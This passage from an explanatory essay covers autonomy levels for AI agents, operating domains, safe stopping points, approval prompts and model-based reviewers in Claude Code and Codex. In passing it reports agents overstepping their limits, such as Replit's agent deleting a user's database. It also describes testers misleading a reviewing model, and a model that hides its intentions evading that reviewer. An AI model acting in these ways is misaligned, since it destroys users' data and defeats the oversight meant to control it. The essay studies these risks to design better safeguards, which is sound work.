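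With a shared scale, a company's board, its insurer and a regulator could all mean the same thing by "Level 3". Controls could then be stricter at higher levels. Reavis suggests that a Level 1 agent might need only a business owner's approval and a yearly review, while a Level 4 agent would need an executive to accept the risk and perhaps a weekly review. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that without such grades, the same rules would apply to very different agents, which would burden harmless ones or leave dangerous gaps.

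Levels could also help settle who pays for a mistake. *Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability for AI agents, proposes a scale for this purpose that draws on the governance of automated vehicles, with Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as its case study. If Nadia approves a plan that includes deleting backups, she bears much of the responsibility for the loss. If the agent deletes them within boundaries its supplier recommended, she may have a claim against the supplier.

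Sean Falconer of the software company Confluent defends the analogy on similar grounds in VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents*. He argues that SAE's scale succeeds because it divides responsibility between person and machine under stated conditions, and that the sophistication of the car's software matters much less. This reasoning does not depend on anything specific to cars, so it could also apply to AI agents.

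Reavis says he is "genuinely uncertain" whether his proposal is worth developing, and he lists several open questions. The proposal would work as well as SAE's driving levels only if agents resemble cars in several respects.

### One stable task to divide

SAE's levels divide a fixed list of duties, such as steering and watching the road, between the driver and the car. The social researchers Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe object in Technology and Society that, even for cars, this approach assumes people already understand the task they want to automate. They add that it treats progress as replacing the driver and leaves out other ways for people and machines to work together.

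The objection is stronger for Nadia's agent. Under SAE's levels, the user chooses the destination, but Nadia has left the agent to work out part of what counts as success. She hasn't said which month's bill to compare with, or whether the bill must still fall if ticket sales double. If the invoices show that most of the money goes on an unpopular product, the job may turn into deciding whether to close it.

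Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity helps to locate the difficulty. The last column here applies it to Nadia's company.

| Grade | What the agent can do | A matching instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0: None | Pursue no goal, so it is not an agent | None; a screen that displays the bill |
| GC.1: Minimal | Pursue one goal fairly directly | "Switch off this server at 8 p.m." |
| GC.2: Low | Pursue one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | "Find the cheapest server that can run this program" |
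| GC.3: Intermediate | Break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly | "Remove all unused disks, addresses and test servers" |
| GC.4: High | Balance and sequence many subgoals, some of them hard | "Get the bill down to $40,000, keep pages loading within a second and keep 90 days of backups" |
| GC.5: Unbounded | Do all of this, generate its own goals without limit and interpret underspecified objectives | "Cut our cloud bill by 20%" |

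Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo driverless taxi GC.4 for goal complexity, because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route and obeys traffic rules. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools the same grade, so goal complexity alone doesn't separate driving from the work of language agents. An open-ended goal also requires an agent to interpret an underspecified objective, which appears only at GC.5.

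The scale is awkward here because it grades the agent, not the instruction, and because it puts interpreting a vague request in the same grade as generating goals without limit. An agent far short of GC.5 will still act on some interpretation of Nadia's sentence, possibly a bad one. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), which argues that agents should work with people before they work alone, warns that human instructions are often underspecified and that agents without common-sense context can misread them.

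Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest estimating a goal's complexity from the number of steps it takes. This estimate would miss the problem here, since deleting the backups may take a single tool call.

Defenders of levels can reply that Nadia should state her goal better. The software engineer Addy Osmani takes this position in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026). He says that an agent working towards a goal needs a stopping condition that software can measure, and he advises against goals like "improving user experience in general". *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale developed mainly at ExxonMobil. At the fourth of its five levels, agents carry out open-ended work, but people set the goal, the success criteria and the limits beforehand. Failures then come more often from errors in that specification than from carrying it out badly.

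This helps less than it seems to, because a stopping condition specifies when the agent has saved enough, but not what the company would refuse to give up. The 20% target is already measurable, and deleting the backups would meet it. The GC.4 instruction in the table protects page speed and backups, but it would still allow the three-year contract. Nadia could add a line about contracts, but she can't foresee every saving that an agent might find.

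Nadia can still divide the work by function, as Parasuraman and colleagues proposed for automation in general. The agent could find possible savings and estimate their effects, while she decides which ones to make. This doesn't require a complete list of steps, but it lacks the single number that made SAE's scale easy to use.

### Conditions that someone can write down

An operational design domain specifies where and when Ruth's car can drive itself. Falconer says the equivalent of the road for a digital agent is the entire internet, where websites change overnight and services disappear. He considers defining a safe boundary for such an agent one of the biggest unsolved problems. He argues that without one, nobody can offer the kind of guarantee that is becoming standard for cars.

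His own remedy is to give agents bounded problems, with a limited set of tools, data sources and actions. Nadia's agent doesn't need the whole internet, so she could define its domain like this:

- **Accounts:** the test servers and the ticket site, but not the account that holds the backups.
- **Tools:** reading invoices, stopping and resizing servers, and moving files. The agent has no tool for deleting files or signing contracts.
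- **Spending limits:** at most $200 in one-off charges for any change, and $1,000 in total.

This domain excludes the three-year contract, the deletion of backups, and any step that nobody listed, such as switching to a rival provider. The agent can therefore save at most 13% with the options in the table before it has to return to Nadia, much as Ruth has to drive home from the motorway herself. This is sensible because the remaining choice is how much risk the company should accept to save another $3,500 a month, and Nadia is better placed to make that choice.

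An agent's domain, when defined by accounts, tools and spending limits, covers what the agent can reach, but a self-driving car's domain also covers circumstances such as darkness and rain. An agent could therefore stay within its domain and still move a ticket site to smaller servers on the evening before a famous band's tickets go on sale.

Nadia could ban changes for 48 hours before any sale in the company calendar, or whenever the site has more than a certain number of visitors, and ordinary software could enforce both rules. But the software couldn't apply the 48-hour ban to a sale that the marketing team has agreed by phone and not yet entered in the calendar. A car's sensors can detect rain that nobody has reported, but an agent often has no way to detect what people know and haven't written down.

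Stayton and Stilgoe find a related weakness in the driving standard, which defines the operational design domain only in general terms. They want new classifications to focus on the conditions a system needs and put less emphasis on its autonomy. They also call an unconditional Level 5 "nonsensical", because every system works within constraints.

Their criticism supports borrowing the idea of a defined operating domain from the driving levels, but not the level numbers. Nadia would learn more from a page that lists her agent's accounts, its tools and the hours when it must not run than from the label "Level 4".

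The list has to be enforced technically. As Reavis says, a policy that restricts an agent to development systems is meaningless if the agent can still reach the live ones, as the coding agent at PocketOS could.

### A safe place to stop

When a Level 4 driving feature can't continue, it brings the car to a stable stop. Stopping an agent looks even easier, because the program around the model can block further tool calls. Feng and colleagues assume that stopping an agent is worth doing when they give the user an emergency off-switch at their highest autonomy level.

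Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has started. Suppose it is moving customers' old tickets to cheaper storage. It copies the files, updates the site to use the copies, and then deletes the originals. If the agent stops after copying the files, the company pays to store both sets. If it stops partway through updating the site, some customers can't open their tickets.

The order of the steps can make this worse. The agent might move the site to smaller servers and then add a rule that starts extra servers during busy periods. If Nadia presses the off-switch between those steps because something else looks wrong, she may cause a crash that the second step would have prevented.

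Some actions can't be stopped partway. Once the agent has signed the contract, stopping the agent doesn't undo the signature. In *Commit distance*, the software vendor TinyFish uses that term for how far a consequence travels while somebody can still interrupt it, and argues that this distance doesn't depend on the agent's autonomy. Nadia has a month to recover the backups if the cloud provider keeps deleted files for 30 days, but no time if it erases them at once, even if she approved the deletion herself.

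Engineers can still build in safe stopping points. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run networks and computer systems, recommends budgets for tool calls, processed text, time and risk. When an agent reaches the limit of a budget, it must stop, pass the problem to a person or roll back its changes.

Passing the problem to Nadia doesn't help while she is asleep. Rolling back takes further actions, so the budget has to leave room for them. If moving the tickets takes 40 tool calls and undoing the move takes 25, the agent should have at least 65 calls left before it begins. Otherwise it could finish the move, find a fault and run out of budget before it has restored the site.

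The developer can also require the agent to work in a safer order. The agent could add the rule for extra servers before it shrinks the existing ones, and keep the original tickets until a test has opened a sample of the copies. Then it could stop after any step and leave a working site. Reordering the steps can't make a signed contract or a permanent deletion reversible, so somebody has to make those decisions beforehand.

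Much depends on the type of work. Zheng and colleagues point out that a coding agent's changes to source code can usually be undone, because the version control system keeps the earlier version, but an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process cannot.

Cars don't always have a safe place to stop either, and some halt in a live motorway lane. But a hard shoulder can serve any car that breaks down beside it, while an agent's developer has to provide a separate way to undo each kind of change. For an open-ended goal, nobody has a full list of those changes in advance. A developer could limit the agent to kinds of change that already have a tested way to undo them, but this would rule out some useful savings.

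### A level that stays the same between actions

SAE assigns a level to a driving feature while the feature is switched on. Nadia's agent, however, might work at three levels on Reavis's scale in one afternoon, all for the same request. It might switch off test servers within set boundaries (Level 3), seek approval for a plan to move the files (Level 2) and wait for approval of the contract (Level 1).

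Reavis's open questions include whether a system should have a single level or one that varies by capability and context, and how to allow for variation "without making the framework unwieldy". Osmani considers it normal for an engineer working with agents to move between levels several times during a task.

A defender of the analogy could answer that Ruth's car also changes level during a journey. Each of the agent's tools could likewise count as a feature with its own level. The Defense Science Board opposed levels, but it wanted something similar for military ground robots, with commanders delegating particular functions that might change during a mission.

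This works for narrow tools, such as one that only resizes servers. But many agents have a general tool that accepts any command the cloud provider offers. The same tool can list the servers or delete them, so its level would have to depend on the command. Nadia also could not follow a level that changed with each of several hundred tool calls, whereas Ruth can keep track of her car's level because it changes only a few times and she presses a button or gets an alert.

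Stayton and Stilgoe report that car developers describe whole vehicles as "Level Four" while testing them with a safety driver who is responsible for the vehicle. They argue that a vehicle that needs such a driver can be no higher than Level 3 under the industry's own SAE definitions. A software supplier could similarly advertise a cloud agent as "Level 4" when it reaches that level only on test servers.

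SAE's driving levels don't describe every AI agent inside a car. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) proposes six levels of agency for AI agents in vehicles and calls them "orthogonal" to SAE's, meaning that either can change without the other. For example, a car with only Level 2 driving automation might carry an assistant that negotiates with other agents over where to charge the battery. The driver would have to watch the road constantly, but the assistant might act without anyone supervising it.

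### Stricter controls at higher levels

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that controls should depend only on an agent's autonomy level. Such controls would be stricter for an agent that works alone than for one that follows instructions, whatever each of them does. For the study, Claude rated 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents for risk and autonomy on scales of 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions.

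| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a system is running normally | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

If controls became stricter as autonomy increased, the meeting reminder example would get stricter controls than the chemicals example. The scores are rough, because a model produced them and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation. But they are good enough to show that an agent can act independently when little is at stake and under close direction when much more is.

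The study also found that 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 calls in the sample. Controls that suit the average call could easily be too weak for these.

Reavis accepts that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk, and Nadia's agent shows why. He gives "managing dynamic resource scaling across cloud infrastructure" as an example of suitable Level 4 work, but asks whether any AI should have Level 4 autonomy over financial transactions or actions that could do irreversible harm. The agent's cost-cutting job includes both resource scaling and a financial transaction, since it covers resizing the company's servers and signing the contract.

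He therefore suggests a matrix that pairs each level with each type of action. For payments, a Level 1 agent would need approval for every transaction, a Level 2 agent would have a limit on each batch, and a Level 3 agent would have limits on amounts and suppliers.

Zheng and colleagues make a larger change. They argue that scales modelled on SAE's often merge what a system can do with what it may do. In their process, an organisation first assesses an agent's capability, which sets the highest level it could have, and then lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. The stakes therefore help to determine the level, which Reavis originally used to determine the controls.

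Osmani also bases the maximum level of autonomy on risk and reversibility. He would give an agent more autonomy to rewrite a payment system that has strong tests and a clean way to undo changes than to automate documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

A higher level is still a good reason for stricter controls on the same agent doing the same work. If Nadia stops approving changes to the ticket site's servers and nothing else changes, software has to catch the mistakes she would have caught. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that oversight should generally grow with an agent's independence, but they judge the risk by efficacy, which they grade separately. Levels are a poor way to rank different agents, or even different steps of one job. This matters less in driving, because most cars on public roads can do broadly similar kinds of harm.

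### Grading systems, tasks or actions

It is still unclear what a grade should apply to. A grade for the whole system gives a buyer or an insurer one label before the agent does anything, and Cihon and colleagues showed that assessors can work one out from the code without running the agent. But the grade for Nadia's agent would have to reflect either its riskiest step or its typical one. Controls suited to the riskiest step would require her to approve every invoice the agent opened, while controls suited to the typical step would leave the backups unprotected.

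Osmani would instead grade each task, asking "what level does this task deserve" and which checks would justify that level. Nadia could then give the same agent more freedom with the test servers than with the ticket site. Osmani also recommends a written agreement before each run, covering the goal, the scope, what the goal excludes, the tools, the stopping condition, the evidence of success, the budget and who should handle problems.

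An open-ended goal makes this harder because someone has to grade the task before anyone knows what it will involve. An agent told to "cut our cloud bill" might find that the way to save money is to delete backups, which is riskier than the request suggests. Nadia could first give the agent read-only access and ask for a report on possible savings, then grade each proposal as a separate task. She would lose some of the time she hoped to save, but she would know what each step involved before grading it.

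Grading each action distinguishes reading an invoice from deleting a backup, and software can apply the grade just before the action runs. But actions that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. Anthropic acknowledges that it analyzed tool calls separately and so can't reconstruct how they form longer sequences.

Suppose Nadia extends the agent's domain to the backup account but still gives it no tool for deleting files. The agent moves the backups to cheaper storage, which is easy to reverse. The next day it adds a rule that deletes anything there older than 30 days, a common way to control costs. A reviewer who graded each action separately might approve both, but together they delete most of the backups.

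A command that deletes a temporary file may also look almost identical to one that deletes the only copy of a customer database, so software needs information from outside the command to grade it. And a list of several hundred grades would be little help to an insurer comparing two products.

Nadia would do best to combine the three. The supplier could state the most the system can ever do and who is responsible for it. The terms of the task could state the savings target and what must be kept, and software could check each action against those terms before running it. If the terms required 90 days of backups, the software would calculate the effect of the 30-day rule and reject it, even though the agent never called a delete function. The software would not protect the old tax records stored beside the backups unless Nadia had remembered to include them in the terms.

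## Human approval as a limit on autonomy

If Nadia forgot to include the old tax records in her agent's terms, the records are safe only if the agent asks for her approval before adding the deletion rule. OWASP recommends such approval for high-impact actions, and Feng and colleagues built their "approver" level around it. Even when code holds an action until a person agrees, developers can't ensure that the person knows when to refuse.

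### When the agent asks

Suppose Priya's coding agent is still repairing the checkout that charges some customers twice. Her developer could have it ask at four different points.

The agent could ask **before every action**. Priya would then have to approve each file edit and test run, and she might get a hundred questions during one afternoon's repair, nearly all about harmless steps.

An agent could ask for approval **before listed actions**. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory or to submit a job. The rule covers the whole home directory because some files there control the agent's own permissions. Such a list means fewer questions, but the agent will never ask about a harmful action that nobody listed.

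The agent could ask Priya for approval **after making a plan**. She then gets one question about the whole repair, and it is about the purpose of the work, which she understands better than shell commands. But a plan to "remove duplicate payment records" doesn't show which records the agent will select, and the agent may depart from the plan once it starts.

The agent could instead ask **only when something blocks it**. It works freely inside a boundary and asks Priya for approval when it needs to go outside. She gets few requests, but she hears nothing about damage inside the boundary, such as losing an afternoon's unsaved work.

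### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines all four. The table draws on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and a later version of the same guide, *Permission modes*.

| Mode | What Claude Code does unasked | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands in the project folder | The user decides |
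| Plan | Reads files and runs exploratory commands, which a second model usually checks | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything that a second model doesn't block | The agent looks for another way; after repeated blocks the user decides |
| Don't ask | Reads files and takes pre-approved actions | Claude Code refuses it without asking |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few actions, such as deleting the whole home folder, still bring up a prompt by default |

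Until August 2026, new sessions started in manual mode. In current versions, sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS Code start in auto mode unless the user or their company has chosen another mode. Approving a plan can also change the mode, because one of the options is "Yes, and use auto mode". Priya might choose it to approve a repair without realizing that she is also agreeing to be asked fewer questions about it.

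Codex has two settings where Claude Code has one. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do when it runs a command, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which also binds any program that Codex starts. These are the main combinations as of June 2026:

| Sandbox | Approval policy | Effect |
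|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On request | Codex reads files and asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network |
| Read-only | Never | Codex reads files and can do nothing else |
| Workspace | On request | Codex edits and runs commands in the project folder, and asks before it goes outside the folder or uses the network |
| Workspace | Untrusted | Codex edits files but asks before running any command outside a trusted set |
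| None | Never | Codex does anything the user's account allows |

The number of prompts is a poor measure of how much freedom an agent has. Two of these combinations never prompt the user, but one confines Codex to reading and the other removes every limit. Claude Code's "don't ask" and "bypass permissions" modes differ in the same way.

Suppose a hostile package in Priya's project makes the test suite upload her passwords. In Claude Code's manual mode, Priya gets a routine-looking request to run the tests and approves it. Unless she has switched on Claude Code's optional sandbox, the tests run with her account's full access and the upload succeeds. In Codex's workspace setting, the tests run without her approval but have no network connection, so the upload fails even though nobody noticed the attack.

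However, if Codex reports that the tests need the network and she agrees, the passwords get out despite the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox reduces this risk in auto mode. The agent has to name the internet addresses that a command needs, and approval opens those addresses for that command alone.

Users can also set limits in conversation, as Jason Lemkin did before Replit's agent deleted his database. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second model treats an instruction like "don't push" as a reason to block a push. But it rereads the conversation to find the instruction, which is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee, because deny rules apply in every mode.

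### How much an approval step can catch

A simple model shows what approval depends on. Suppose an agent takes n actions, a share h of them would do harm, and a reviewer catches a fraction d of the harmful ones. Then:

harmful actions that pass = n × h × (1 − d)

Say Priya's agents take 10,000 actions in a month, and 0.2% of them, or 20, would do harm. If she reviewed every action and always caught 60% of the harmful ones, 8 would pass. But nobody reads 10,000 prompts with the same care. In this illustration, her attention falls as the month goes on:

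| Prompts | Harmful actions among them | Share she catches | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 2 | 60% | 0.8 |
| Next 2,000 | 4 | 30% | 2.8 |
| Last 7,000 | 14 | 10% | 12.6 |
| Whole month | 20 | 19% | 16.2 |

If the agents instead ask only before actions on a high-impact list, Priya gets 300 prompts. The list covers 16 of the 20 harmful actions, and the other 4 run without approval. With so few prompts to read, Priya catches 70% of the 16, so 16 × 0.3 + 4 = 8.8 harmful actions get through, a little over half as many as before.

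If the list covers a share c of the harmful actions, the formula becomes n × h × (1 − c × d). A list therefore does better than full review when c × d is larger than the share of harmful actions a reviewer would catch by reading everything. In this example, c × d is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, while the share caught by full review is 0.19. The list would have to miss almost three-quarters of the harmful actions before full review became the better choice.

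However, a reviewer who never tired and kept catching 60% would do slightly better than the list. The argument for asking for approval less often depends on how much reviewers' attention falls in practice, which only experiments can measure.

The formula also counts a lost scratch file and a lost customer database as one harmful action each, so it understates the value of a list that covers the worst actions and misses the trivial ones.

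### What people do with the prompts

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate, which Parkinson and colleagues also cite, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither figure proves that users have stopped reading the prompts, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of actions if 2 in every 1,000 were harmful. To measure attention, researchers have to use requests that they know are dangerous.

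Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Priya's average in the illustration was higher, at 19%.

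The study probably understates how attentive people are at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic was preparing to replace manual approval when it published the result. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Even so, real developers would have to be several times as attentive as these testers to catch even half of such commands.

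Approval rates also seem to depend on what people are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern taste rather than danger, but they show that people read some requests before answering.

Fatigue also leads people to turn off approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules cover any program written in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the approval process contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the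 prompt told the user too little. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting, with experience, from approving each step to watching and intervening. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in interruptions, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Users can interrupt a repair that is slowly going wrong, but a deletion that takes a second finishes before they can react.

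*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading secret files, using the internet and running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not reliably less likely to say this than everyone else (61% compared with 67%).

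Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were more careful with four of the seven types of action, perhaps because they had something definite to check. These results come from volunteers describing their own behaviour, so they are better evidence of patterns than of true rates.

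The survey also suggests that permission prompts don't address the main reasons developers step in. Developers most often did so because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command.

### Fewer questions did not mean better answers

People who don't write software will increasingly supervise agents too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people oversee an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. Prompts described each action in plain language.

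| How the assistant got permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The participant set a rule in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data | 10.9 | 40% |

Participants who set their own rules blocked significantly less than those who had to approve every action. The difference between the own-rules group and the model-review group was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

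This result complicates the model, in which reviewers catch more when they see fewer prompts. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, so the study can't rule out fatigue over a working day. But it shows that cutting prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful. Participants may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk, though the study didn't test this.

In the second row, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to people for approval, so every failure was a person approving one. Most people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which does little harm, but more than a third also approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet.

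### What research on automation adds

Older studies found a similar trade-off in other machines. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people and machines together did better at routine work, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the machine selected actions rather than only analysing information. An agent selects an action when it proposes a command for approval. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about whether such findings hold for operators of complex systems apply here too.

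Drivers who have to take over from an automated car face a related problem. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulator took between about 2 and about 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Priya has more time than these drivers, because an agent that has asked for approval can wait while she reads, but she too has to work out what has been going on. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written.

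### A second model as the reviewer

Both companies now let users have a model answer the approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, existing rules apply first, and reading and ordinary edits in the project folder go ahead. A separate model, the classifier, allows or blocks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files, so the agent's explanations can't sway its decisions and text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets the prompts again.

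OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would go outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent's limits on files and network access stay the same and only the reviewer changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and manual approval would have interrupted users for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of those and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after 3.

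In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, regardless of how long the session had lasted. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. A routine human check on top of the classifier would therefore have added little, at least with reviewers like these.

The classifier's record on real mistakes is weaker. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 cases in which an agent in real use had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them, or about 9. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, the user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier counted this as consent to overwrite the project's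 shared history.

With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would let through about 3 of the 20 harmful actions in Priya's month. In the same test, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be about 40 of hers, so around 70% of all its blocks would be false alarms. False alarms do little harm when the agent tries another route. But if every block went to Priya for a decision, she would soon learn that most were mistakes and might start approving the actions without checking them.

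### Safeguard, formality or a job for a model

Supporters of human approval as a necessary safeguard can argue that only the user knows what she meant. The classifier typically errs by misjudging consent, a mistake the user would not make if she read the prompt. Anthropic itself warns users not to give up careful human review when an agent works on critical systems. But people may not review most prompts carefully. The evidence for human judgment concerns plans and other questions that people find worth reading, while most agents' prompts are single commands that arrive by the dozen.

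Critics consider approval a formality or, in the title of Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an illusion. Approval that is only a formality can be worse than no approval, because it leaves a record that someone agreed. If Priya approves a command that wipes her order history, the agent's supplier can point to her "yes" and shift the blame to her, even if she saw only one line of code, had a few seconds to decide, and so had little control.

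This is a strong objection to unreadable prompts, but not to approval in general. Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions of every action, blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to wording alone. A company that relies on approval could test its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did. If reviewers catch only one in twenty, the company should not treat their approval as a safeguard.

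The case for handing most approval decisions to a model rests on the catch rates, nearly all of which come from companies that sell the models. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded these sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The model's grading may contain errors, and because users chose their own mode, the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

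Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by attacking it with invented cases. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

A model's mistakes are also likely to be more consistent than a person's. Priya might miss a dangerous command on Tuesday and catch the same one on Wednesday, but a model that misjudges a type of command will probably do so repeatedly, for every customer, and an attacker who finds the gap can keep using it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands. They add that the reviewer offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

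These weaknesses are a reason to put firm limits around the reviewing model, so that a wrong decision can do less damage. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such limits for the company's own staff, who must keep Codex in a sandbox. A model reviews requests to leave the sandbox, and connections to unfamiliar websites need approval.

### Asking before what nobody can undo

Whichever reviewer a company uses, it has to decide which actions still need a person's approval. A sensible test is whether anyone can easily undo the action. Users lose little by checking an easily reversed change afterwards, but the agent should ask them before making one that is hard or impossible to reverse.

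Both products already apply this test in places. Claude Code lets ordinary edits in the project folder skip the classifier partly because version control makes them easy to review. Codex recommends its workspace setting for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders. It also stops the agent from writing to the folder where version control stores earlier copies, so the agent can't destroy the copies needed to undo its work.

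If 0.8% of her agents' actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's February study, Priya would see only 80 of the 10,000 under this test. That is about four each working day, few enough to read properly.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Resetting a project to its last saved version is harmless unless the programmer has unsaved work, which the reset would destroy. Claude Code therefore checks for unsaved work before the classifier judges such a command. Software that classifies tools by their descriptions can't do this. Yan built a program of that kind and simulated a rule that banned one category of action at a time. The rule failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category. If harmful actions were spread evenly among the tools, the model's c would be at most 0.86 before anyone had read a prompt.

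Being able to undo an action also helps only if someone notices in time. If the agent lists a $380 coffee machine at $38, Priya can correct the price in seconds, but by then she may have to honor fifty orders at the lower price. Reading a password file changes nothing, but if the password then reaches a stranger, replacing it won't recover the customer records the stranger has already copied. So the test has to cover what an action can lead to before anyone is likely to look, as well as whether the system can undo it.

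An agent that needs approval for irreversible actions can still work overnight. It could finish the repair, test it on a copy of the shop and prepare refunds for customers who paid twice, then leave the refunds for Priya to approve in the morning. If there are four requests, each showing the customer's name and the two payments side by side, she will probably read them. With two hundred, she will need software to check that each customer paid twice, and can then review only the refunds it can't confirm.

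## How much autonomy to allow, and who decides

Even if Priya's agent is good enough to send the refunds itself, she still has to decide whether it should. Companies also separate ability from permission with their staff. A buyer who is able to negotiate a $2 million contract may still need a director's signature. Zheng and colleagues build on this comparison in their framework, which rates what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do.

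### Two ratings for one agent

| Level | Capability (C1 to C5): what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy (A1 to A5): what the organisation lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | Do a small task each time a person calls it ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Recommend, while people carry out every action ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Carry out several steps under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit the damage ("eyes on") |
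| 4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of single steps ("mind on") |
| 5 | Run whole operations, monitoring them and adapting | Decide and act within policies that people have authorised ("mind off") |

An assessor first rates the agent's capability, which caps its autonomy, so a C4 agent can have A4 at most. The assessor then checks whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if it isn't, drops one level and checks again. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organisation has to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to end up between A1 and A3.

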